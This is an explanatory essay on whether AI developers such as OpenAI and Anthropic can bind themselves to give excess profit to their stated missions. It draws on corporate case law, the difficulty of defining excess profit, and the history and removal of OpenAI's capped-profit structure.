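# Mission-driven AI companies and the commitment of excess profit to a stated purpose

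## Who is owed a company's profit

A mission-driven company is a business that states a purpose beyond making money for its owners. Several of the largest developers of artificial intelligence describe themselves this way, and some have promised that part of their earnings will go to that purpose instead of to investors or founders. These promises usually cover excess profit, meaning whatever remains once the company has met a stated threshold, such as its running costs or a maximum return to investors. The value of such a promise depends on rules, much older than AI, about who has a claim on a company's profit and how far the people in charge may send it elsewhere.

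OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of the four developers that matter most here. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, quotes the company's published principles, which define artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* the two have the same mission. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

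Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind has a similarly worded mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that its parent company, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. It began as a Nevada public benefit corporation and gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

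### Shares, dividends and directors

A company raises money by selling shares. An ordinary share carries economic rights, which are a claim on money, and voting rights, which are mostly the right to elect the directors who oversee the business. When the company makes a profit, it can pay some of it to shareholders as a dividend or keep the money as retained earnings and spend it on growth.

Strictly speaking, nobody is owed a company's profit as it comes in. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Ostrander (1919), writing for the Michigan Supreme Court, repeated the settled rule that directors "and they alone" may declare a dividend, and added that undistributed profit belongs to the corporation. Shareholders have the last claim, on whatever is left after workers, suppliers, lenders and the tax authorities have been paid. They can receive money through dividends, by selling their shares for more than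 they paid, or from the division of what the company has when it closes.

Fiduciary duty stops directors from taking the profit for themselves in the meantime. It is the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, which in an ordinary company means the corporation and its shareholders. Courts enforce it fairly lightly. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made honestly, on reasonable information and without a personal stake in the outcome. In an older New Jersey case quoted in Ostrander, the court called a good-faith decision on profits final "though the result may show that it was injudicious".

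Together, these rules give directors wide discretion. They may pay no dividend for years, raise wages, cut prices or build a factory that never recovers its cost. Whether they may do these things *for the sake of* people other than the shareholders is a harder question, and lawyers draw mostly on two cases to answer it.

### Ford's surplus

In the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had just finished the best year in its history. It had a surplus of almost $112 million, nearly $54 million of it in cash and municipal bonds, and could expect to make more than $60 million in the year ahead. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, had decided to pay shareholders only their regular dividend of $1.2 million a year indefinitely, and to spend the rest on doubling the plant and building an iron smelter. He also planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, which the court calculated would reduce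 income by at least $48 million a year. He said his ambition was to "spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". John and Horace Dodge, brothers who held a minority of the shares, sued the company.

They won the dividend but failed to stop the expansion. Even if Ford had set aside the whole cost of its building plans at once, about $24 million, it would still have had nearly $30 million in hand. Ostrander therefore held that the directors had a duty to pay out a large sum, and he upheld the amount the trial court had set. He did not block the factory or the smelter, reasoning that judges "are not business experts". The price cut also stood, since the company could raise its prices again.

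The case is famous for its reasoning. Ostrander wrote that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of ...". Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but they may not change it or withhold profits from shareholders to devote them to other purposes. He allowed incidental humanitarian spending, such as building a hospital for employees, but distinguished it from a general plan to benefit mankind at other people's expense.

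How much authority this carries is open to dispute. Rhee (2023) treats the famous sentence as a gratuitous remark, with some justification, since the older rule against holding a large idle surplus would have been enough to decide the case. Roe (2021) points out that Ford had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for its new River Rouge factory, so it had commercial reasons to keep its money, whatever its founder said about mankind. Even so, the passage on withholding profits bears directly on excess profit. If the board of an ordinary company simply resolved to send its surplus to humanity against its shareholders' wishes, it would be doing what Ostrander said a board could not do.

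### Craigslist's culture

The more recent case comes from Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, including OpenAI Group and Anthropic. Craigslist runs a classified-advertising site that was almost entirely free at the time. It charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York, and it refused to carry third-party advertising. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned most of the shares. The auction company eBay owned the other 28.4%. It had bought out a third shareholder in 2004 for $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each.

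In 2007 eBay launched a site that competed with craigslist. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, responded with several defensive measures. The most important was a rights plan, which would dilute the stake of any shareholder who passed a set limit. The plan kept eBay from buying more shares and made it hard for eBay to sell its holding in one block. The two men said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to someone like eBay.

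In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, Chandler (2010) found that Newmark and Buckmaster had acted to punish eBay for competing, and had only afterwards claimed to be defending the company's culture. He canceled the rights plan and a share issue that had cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. He also considered their argument as if it had been sincere. He wrote that he admired the wish to serve communities, but that a for-profit corporation is "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends", at least when other stockholders want a return on their investment. He held that directors who choose that form must act to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

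The ruling was limited. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for anything, and he noted that the two men could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority. He also applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule, because directors who fend off a shareholder may be protecting their own position. Under the ordinary rule, he said, courts do not question a rational judgment that higher pay, a charitable gift or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He ruled against Newmark and Buckmaster partly because they made no serious attempt to show any such benefit. More guarded directors could probably have run the same free website without ever having to defend it, by saying that free listings attract the people paying customers want to reach.

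Another remark in the opinion matters a good deal for AI companies. Chandler wrote that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, "there would be no one to object", but they were limited because another investor also had money at stake.

### How much an ordinary company may give away

Early courts regarded charitable donations as beyond a board's powers, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 122* recounts. Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* now gives every corporation the power to make donations for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes, whether or not its charter mentions them, and it sets no maximum.

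Judges supplied a rough limit on corporate giving. In *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, as summarized by Lexplug, a company with income of more than $19 million had given $528,000 to a foundation that its majority stockholder controlled. The Delaware court asked whether the gift was reasonable, using as a guide the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, then 5% of income. The gift was less than 3%, and the court upheld it. Some judges might now allow much more. *May A Board Give All The Corporate Assets To Charity?* reports a talk in which J. Travis Laster, a vice chancellor of the same court, said that he would ask only whether a donation was rational, which is an easier test to pass than reasonableness. His remarks were not a ruling, however, and the two tests differ most for gifts that take a large share of a very large profit, as the ones discussed here would.

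The statute allows a board to give but does not require it to, so a board that gave generously last year may give nothing this year. An ordinary company's donations depend on its current directors. Anyone who wants the donations to continue under later directors needs a stronger mechanism.

### The nonprofit and its surplus

The oldest such device is the nonprofit. A nonprofit can charge for its services, pay its managers well and finish the year with a profit, but it may not distribute that profit to the people who control it. This rule is called the non-distribution constraint, and it means that a nonprofit has no shareholders in the usual sense. The Dodges could still hope to receive the profit Ford kept back, whereas a nonprofit hospital has no owners to receive its profit and must eventually spend it on its purpose.

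The standard explanation for why anyone would accept such a rule is what the legal scholar Henry Hansmann in 1980 called contract failure. Someone who buys a chair can inspect it and buy the next one elsewhere, so the seller's wish for profit does the buyer little harm. But a patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals, and a donor who pays to feed strangers abroad may never learn whether the food arrived. In such cases a supplier could quietly skimp and keep the difference. A supplier that cannot pay out the difference has less reason to skimp, so patients and donors can trust it more.

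Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, accept this as a starting point but think it leaves too much out. Nonprofits also control breweries, candy makers and furniture chains, whose customers can judge the products without relying on the company's legal form. They argue that a shared purpose partly replaces oversight by shareholders, because it keeps managers in line and gives employees a reason to care. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) is more critical. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that Hansmann's followers use a flawed method when they compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each gain from cheating.

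So the constraint does not guarantee good behavior. But Hansmann's reasoning seems to apply to a promise to benefit humanity, because most of the intended beneficiaries buy nothing from the company, sign no contract with it and cannot check what it does on their behalf.

### Conduct and money

A nonprofit's purpose determines both what the organization makes, sells and refuses to do, and where its surplus goes. People tend to treat these as a single commitment because the nonprofit form combines them, but a company can easily adopt one without the other.

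Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, puts its profits to public use without having to brew or sell beer any differently from its rivals. A nonprofit foundation controls it and, as Hwang and Lund describe, spends the dividends on basic research in the sciences and humanities. Similarly, the trust company that controls the candy maker Hershey also manages the endowment of a school for low-income children. At the *Guardian* newspaper, the restriction is on how the paper does its work, because its only shareholder, the Scott Trust, exists to keep editorial interests free of commercial pressure. Craigslist also restricted its conduct rather than its profits, though the legal basis for this was doubtful. The site was mostly free, and any profit belonged to its three shareholders.

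Anthropic has made commitments about both its conduct and its money. Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company's filings pledge it to pursue humanity's long-term benefit through responsible AI development. The company has also promised a "public benefit" fund no less than 5% of its stock, and the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. These financial pledges could be kept even if Anthropic built its systems carelessly, and Anthropic could build its systems carefully while paying all its excess profit to shareholders. Google bound neither its conduct nor its use of profit when it went public in 2004. Its prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

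The OpenAI Foundation both controls OpenAI and owns shares in it, though it could in principle lose its control and keep its shares, or the reverse. Ownership of the shares matters more to people who worry that AI will concentrate wealth, and control matters more to those who worry that the company will release a dangerous product.

### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, which would seem the natural form for a company with a mission to benefit humanity because it binds both conduct and money. Not For Private Gain recounts that by 2019 OpenAI believed it needed more capital than it could raise in donations, so it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money in exchange for capped returns. Five years later, the cap had become an obstacle to raising money. In a December 2024 statement quoted in The News' *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public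 benefit corporation, raise capital*, OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI (2024) presented the change as good for the nonprofit too, because a successful business would leave it better funded.

That argument is convenient for a company that wants investors, but AI companies do need large amounts of money. They must pay to train and run their systems, and Lévesque describes those costs as ever-rising. Even enormous revenue has not reliably covered them. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Donors get nothing back, and so far only the prospect of a return, which may be many times the original sum, has attracted money in the amounts these companies want.

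AI companies are raising very large amounts from investors. Anthropic (2026) reported that its stock-market listing in November 2026 brought in about $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself. It raised a further $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The listing had raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters took up their option on extra shares, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called that a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Alphabet's Google, which has one of the world's most profitable businesses, also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly raising another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion,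 according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

A company that raises this much money takes on many of the "other stockholders" Chandler had in mind. They have paid for a claim on future profit, so any part of that profit promised to humanity reduces what they receive.

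## What counts as excess profit

The size of a promise to give away excess profit depends on the profit threshold and who can change it. Accounting rules define net profit, and auditors check it, but no standard defines "excess". The term's meaning depends on the definition in the company's promise, if there is one.

A hypothetical company has promised all its excess profit to humanity. It takes in $10 billion a year by selling access to AI models. Its running costs are $6 billion, which covers salaries, rent, electricity and the computing that serves its customers. Its managers also want $3.5 billion for next year's computing, mostly to train new models, and $0.5 billion to add to reserves for bad years.

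### Where the threshold can sit

If the threshold is running costs alone, the company owes humanity $4 billion. Managers set most of those costs through ordinary budgeting, and accountants decide which year each cost belongs to. A company that buys $3 billion of chips usually spreads the price over the years it expects to use them, which comes to $0.5 billion a year over six years or $1 billion a year over three. If the finance chief decides, perhaps correctly, that the chips will be out of date in three years rather than six, this year's excess falls by $0.5 billion. This threshold also leaves nothing for growth, so the company would have to borrow or sell shares to expand.

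A more cautious promise lets the company add to its reserves first, which brings the excess down to $3.5 billion. The board decides how large the reserves should be, and no figure is obviously right. Six months of running costs would be $3 billion for this company, and two years would be $12 billion. A board that chose two years could put the entire $4 billion into reserves each year for three years.

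If the company may also deduct its planned reinvestment, the $3.5 billion for computing is subtracted too and no excess remains. The board sets this threshold when it approves a spending plan, and can raise it by approving a bigger plan. The Michigan court that ordered Ford to pay a dividend made a similar calculation, deducting the whole cost of Ford's building plans before deciding that the company could afford the dividend. That calculation worked because Ford wanted a particular factory and smelter at a known price.

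Under a fixed return, by contrast, profit counts as excess once investors have received a total they agreed with the company when they invested. Suppose investors put $5 billion into the invented company, with returns capped at three times that sum, or $15 billion. If the company pays out its full $4 billion every year, investors receive all of it for three years and $3 billion in the fourth. Humanity receives the remaining $1 billion that year and the full $4 billion each year after that.

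The main attraction of a return cap is that managers cannot change it by themselves. But managers and investors can agree to raise it, and humanity has no say in that negotiation unless someone represents it. New investors also get caps of their own, so raising another $5 billion on the same terms would put a further $15 billion ahead of humanity's claim. OpenAI used such a cap from 2019, limiting its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. A cap also leaves the earlier difficulties in place, because money counts toward it only when the company pays it out. If the board reinvests everything, both investors and humanity have to wait for their share.

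The last possibility ignores profit and uses a rise in the company's market value. Suppose the invented company promises humanity 2% of its stock each time its market value grows by half. If the value rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, humanity receives shares worth about $3 billion, even in a year without profit. Buyers and sellers determine the share price, so managers cannot eliminate the gain by budgeting more spending. They can still choose the starting value or make the gift optional. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a fund with the same proportions, in which each addition comes "at the board's discretion".

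### Pay, share awards and suppliers

Even the simplest threshold, running costs, is open to ordinary business decisions that shrink the excess without breaking the promise.

The most obvious way to reduce the excess is to pay people more. If salaries and bonuses rise by $1 billion, the hypothetical company's running costs reach $7 billion and the excess falls from $4 billion to $3 billion. The raise may be justified, since the company has to keep researchers its rivals want to hire. But it still moves $1 billion from humanity to the staff, and the managers who approve it may benefit themselves.

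If the company gives its staff $1 billion in new shares on top of their salaries, standard accounting treats the award as a cost, so profit drops from $4 billion to $3 billion even though no cash has left the company. Many companies also publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves share awards out, and on that measure the excess is still $4 billion. Tying the promise to adjusted profit would keep the award from reducing the amount promised to humanity. Existing shareholders would still own a smaller part of the company, so a charity that held shares would bear some of the award's cost.

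Prices are the least visible route. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of the invented company and sells it $2 billion of computing a year. If the two agree to raise the price by half, running costs rise by $1 billion and the excess falls to $3 billion. The cloud company receives the whole $1 billion as a seller, but as a shareholder it would have received only $100 million from a dividend of the same size. A return cap makes the higher price even more tempting, because it limits what investors receive on their shares but not what they charge for services.

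AI companies often buy from their own investors. OpenAI paid Microsoft, an investor that also sells it computing, $17.2 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026). Its total revenue that year was $13.07 billion. Of the seven companies that bought Anthropic stock privately in November 2026, five already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

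None of this is evidence that anyone overpaid. Training a large model is expensive whoever supplies the computing, and Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights does not show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. But outsiders can rarely check the prices. A serious promise about excess profit would need a rule for such deals, perhaps requiring approval by directors without ties to the supplier or a comparison with what other customers pay.

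### When research is the mission

Research spending can reduce excess profit far more than pay or prices can. A brewer like Carlsberg can only put so much money into brewing before the returns shrink, which leaves something for its foundation. An AI company that regards research as its mission may never reach that point, because it can always train a larger model and describe it as work for humanity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", wording that makes building the product part of the purpose.

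Spending excess profit on a company's own mission-related work arguably fulfils the promise. A nonprofit hospital that puts its surplus into a new ward does what its donors hoped, and few would say it should have given the money to a different charity. If the purpose is to make AI safe, a developer's own researchers may be better placed than any outside group because they can study the most capable models first. Anthropic takes roughly this view. It says that most of what it does for its mission "takes place inside the company", and its examples are safety research, applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions.

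Defenders can also argue that a dollar the company reinvests now may become several dollars to give away later. This is true of some dollars, but the argument is weak for a company that keeps growing, because the same reasoning will apply every year and gives the board no basis for deciding when to stop reinvesting.

The main objection is that investors own the hypothetical company, whereas the hospital with the new ward has no shareholders. If the company spends $3.5 billion on computing and the resulting model sells well, its investors become richer. A competitor with no mission would probably have bought the same computers. Anthropic acknowledges that mission and profit overlap, and says it keeps its research and discounts inside the company because they have "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit.

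Competition also gives AI companies a continuing need for money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. Any company that believes this will always have a use for another $3.5 billion. Lévesque describes the result more bluntly, writing that the leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market".

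The objection seems right about money, though research spending may still be a good way to pursue the mission. A promise to give up excess profit matters only if it changes what the company does with the money. A useful test is whether an ordinary competitor would have spent it the same way. Computing for the next commercial model almost certainly fails this test. Safety research that the company publishes for its rivals to use may pass, at least in part, and so may a discount that brings in no later business.

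A small company whose mission is research can keep a promise to return any surplus to that mission by hiring another researcher. In effect, it has promised not to pay dividends. This is a real restriction for a nonprofit, because no one owns the organization as it grows. But if the company has shareholders, reinvesting the surplus can make their shares more valuable, and they can sell those shares.

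A tighter promise could limit the deduction for reinvestment to, for example, half of what remained after running costs. The invented company could then deduct $2 billion for computing and $0.5 billion for reserves, and would owe humanity $1.5 billion. It would have to find the other $1.5 billion for computing elsewhere, most likely from investors, who would want to know why it was giving money away while asking them for funding.

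### Current results

OpenAI currently has no profit to divide. It lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Part of that loss came from accounting charges for its conversion to a for-profit structure. The operating loss, which excludes those charges, was $20.92 billion according to 杨, and research and development cost $19.18 billion. OpenAI's other costs alone therefore exceeded its revenue by about $1.7 billion, so the argument about reinvestment does not yet matter for OpenAI.

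In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. That figure excludes $2.6 billion in share awards, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With them included, the loss was $13.5 billion.

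Anthropic is closer to a profit, and whether it has one depends on the measure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and the table gives three results for that quarter. The adjusted figure comes from *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), and the other two come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

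| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating income | Revenue minus operating costs, leaving out share awards and charitable contributions | $2.5 billion profit |
| Operating result | Revenue minus all operating costs | $567 million loss |
| Net result | The operating result plus financial items, chiefly a charge on convertible notes | $23.3 billion loss |

Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to give its lenders, and accounting rules required it to record that increase as a loss. The net loss therefore mostly reflects investors' higher valuation of the company, which makes it a poor basis for a commitment of excess profit to humanity.

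Anthropic's operating loss includes about $2 billion in charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations with company stock. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If Anthropic had promised humanity a share of its operating profit, its charitable donations would have left no profit to share. A careful definition of excess profit has to specify whether the company measures the excess before or after deducting donations.

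Measuring profit by cash flow gives yet another result. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, it had an operating loss of roughly $0.7 billion. The two measures can differ because some costs, such as share awards, use no cash, and because companies do not always receive or pay cash in the period when they record the sale or cost. A large cash balance is also a poor guide to profit. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, but most of its cash came from investors rather than from profit.

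A company could instead promise a percentage of its revenue, so that its costs wouldn't matter, but revenue also depends on accounting choices. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The same percentage would therefore be a somewhat stricter commitment for Anthropic.

If the threshold for excess profit allows for planned reinvestment, Anthropic has no excess and is unlikely to have any soon. Signed contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion between October 2026 and September 2027, according to Zinner, and nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion over four quarters. Revenue may well grow past that, but the company's commitments total $895.4 billion over a longer period, so the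 threshold will keep rising too.

Ordinary shareholders are not receiving any profit either. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it does not plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). For now, shareholders, including charities, can get money from their stock only by selling it.

### From profit to shares

These results explain why recent commitments have mostly taken the form of stock. A pledged percentage of profit yields nothing in a year of losses, but stock can still be valuable because buyers pay today for profits they expect in later years. Anthropic could therefore make a very large gift during a year of operating losses by putting 5% of its stock into its public benefit fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculated that this stake was worth about $74 billion on November 23.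 The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also largely in shares of OpenAI Group.

Giving shares also suits a company that needs its cash for computing. The other shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up with a smaller part of the business. Weinberg draws attention to that cost in the donation-matching program in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Shares also avoid much of the trouble with defining excess profit. If the invented company spends its whole $4 billion on research, a promise based on profit may yield nothing, but a charity that owns stock still gains if the research succeeds.

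However, the charity also shares the investors' risks. Canelakes estimates that the value of Anthropic's stock-based charitable commitments fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion between the Thursday of its market debut and the following Monday because the share price dropped. Until the charity sells its shares, it also benefits from a high share price like any other investor, which could be awkward if the purpose ever called for the company to slow down.

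A shareholding also gives humanity a much smaller claim than the original promise if the company becomes extremely profitable. If the invented company had $100 billion left above its threshold and paid it all out, humanity would receive all of it under the original promise, but $5 billion if it held 5% of the shares instead.

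## Capping what investors can receive

OpenAI once capped the returns its investors and employees could earn and gave its nonprofit everything above the cap. It introduced this arrangement in March 2019 with OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI (2019) expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees, which would leave nearly all of the money to the nonprofit.

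### The 2019 partnership

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the proceeds. The nonprofit was the general partner. The limited partners were the investors and the employees. Employees received interests in the company much as staff at other startups receive stock.

The paperwork for OpenAI's investors opened with a large purple box warning them that the mission came ahead of their returns. The company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, repeats part of that warning, which said that OpenAI was "under no obligation" to make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Investors with a capped interest therefore had a maximum return but no minimum return or payment date.

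OpenAI negotiated each partner's cap in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and the company expected lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compares the first-round cap to the return from investing early in a very successful startup, so it would limit payouts only in an exceptional case. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

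Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on payments to investors and employees.

In the Stanford eCorner talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, compared a capped stake to a bond. A bond ends once the borrower has repaid it, whereas an ordinary share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts. He said OpenAI had a "finite obligation" and would become a nonprofit again after meeting it.

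### The order of payment

In an example TechCrunch used on the day of the announcement, an investor who put $10 million into OpenAI's first round could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the payouts would have been $1.5 billion without the cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If the share were $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

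That example covers only one investor. With many holders, the order of payment also matters, because those paid later bear more of the risk that the money runs out. The University of Michigan, a first-round investor, was ahead of Microsoft, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit's claim on the excess came last. Under the terms in force from 2023, the nonprofit would receive that money only after every capped holder had received its full amount, so the $500 million in the example might first have gone to other holders who had not yet reached their caps.

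Outsiders could only guess how much other holders could receive ahead of the nonprofit until May 2026, when the figures came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion under the 2023 terms to pay every holder's maximum. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's share was $92 billion, on an investment of about $13 billion. That is roughly seven times the investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits.

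The 100-times limit accounted for little of the $275 billion total. Michigan had invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. Khosla Ventures and a fund tied to the investor Reid Hoffman had each invested $50 million. At 100 times, these three stakes come to $12 billion, less than 5% of the total. Most of the rest came from lower multiples on much larger sums, along with the employees' interests.

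The nonprofit also held a capped interest, which it received in 2019 in exchange for the technology it gave the partnership. An independent valuation put that contribution at $60.8 million, and the nonprofit's cap was $6.08 billion. Schizer objected that this was only about 2% of the total, while Microsoft's cap was 15 times as large. His comparison omits that the nonprofit's cap was 100 times its contribution, while Microsoft's was seven times the billions of dollars it had supplied. The nonprofit's main asset was always the excess, and Schizer's more serious complaint was that the 2023 terms had reduced it. OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony on its practices and governance, Local News Matters reported.

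### A cap that grew

In 2023 *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not acknowledge the change at the time, according to the forum post, but evidence at the trial largely confirmed it. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent his board a memo that projected the $92 billion return and gave the 20% annual increase in a footnote. GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures on the witness stand. According to Luciano-Adams, the increase came on top of an adjustment for inflation and would run until Microsoft had received its target. The memo confirms the increase for Microsoft, while Schizer described the increases as applying to investors generally.

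A sum that grows 20% a year doubles in just under four years and reaches 6.2 times its original size in ten. Microsoft's $92 billion would have become about $570 billion after ten increases, and the whole $275 billion about $1.7 trillion, before inflation and assuming OpenAI had paid nothing in the meantime. If the rule also covered the first investors, their limit would have risen from 100 times their money to about 619 times.

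Some increase in the cap is easy to defend because OpenAI could delay payment indefinitely, and a fixed sum loses value over time. Without compensation for the delay, investors would have had good reason to press for early payouts, which could have hurt the research. Adjusting for inflation alone would have preserved the value of what they were owed, but investors in a risky company normally expect more.

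At 20%, however, OpenAI might never pay off Sutskever's bond. The first year's increase on $275 billion is $55 billion, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If the company paid out less than that, it would end the year owing more than when it started. The nonprofit's excess would shrink unless the value of the business rose by more than the caps did.

When Musk testified, a lawyer for OpenAI reminded him of earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with the agreements he said the company had broken. Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point" (Fortune, 2026). He had an obvious interest in that answer, but his point holds, because a cap above any plausible profit doesn't limit what investors receive.

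### The change to ordinary shares

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. In the announcement, OpenAI described the existing profit shares as capped but did not say what would happen to the caps. Fortune (2024) inferred that limits on investors' returns were likely to change. In January 2025, press reports valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at around $30 billion.

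In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to move to ordinary stock. Altman told employees in a letter that the company was replacing its "complex capped-profit structure" with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (OpenAI, 2025). He called this a change of structure, not a sale.

The exchange took effect on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The exchange removed the profit caps, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

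Microsoft's new shares were worth approximately $135 billion at the time, according to OpenAI. Under the old terms, Microsoft could have received at most $92 billion plus whatever increases had taken effect, at an unknown date and only if the profits came. The new shares were already worth more than that, and their value had no upper limit. Nadella defended Microsoft's gains by citing the risk of losing everything, telling the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The risk is a fair argument for a high return, but Microsoft had accepted a limit when the risk was greatest.

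### The arguments over removing it

OpenAI wanted to change its structure mainly so that it could raise more money. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. By May 2025 Altman was writing that supplying its services to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and possibly trillions. The lawyers' letter to California's attorney general stated that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them conventional shares. Others had invested on condition that the structure changed soon. SoftBank, a Japanese company, could have cut its $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

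This is good evidence that investors wanted a conversion, but it explains much less about why OpenAI had to release its earlier investors from their caps. OpenAI already had their money, so it could have left their caps in place and sold uncapped shares to new investors. It may have begun to do so, because Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently". OpenAI could answer that a mixture of capped and uncapped interests is hard to value and awkward to list on a stock exchange. A capped stake also stops motivating an employee once it nears its limit. Those are reasons to give everyone the same kind of share, but the nonprofit could still have asked for a high price for its claim.

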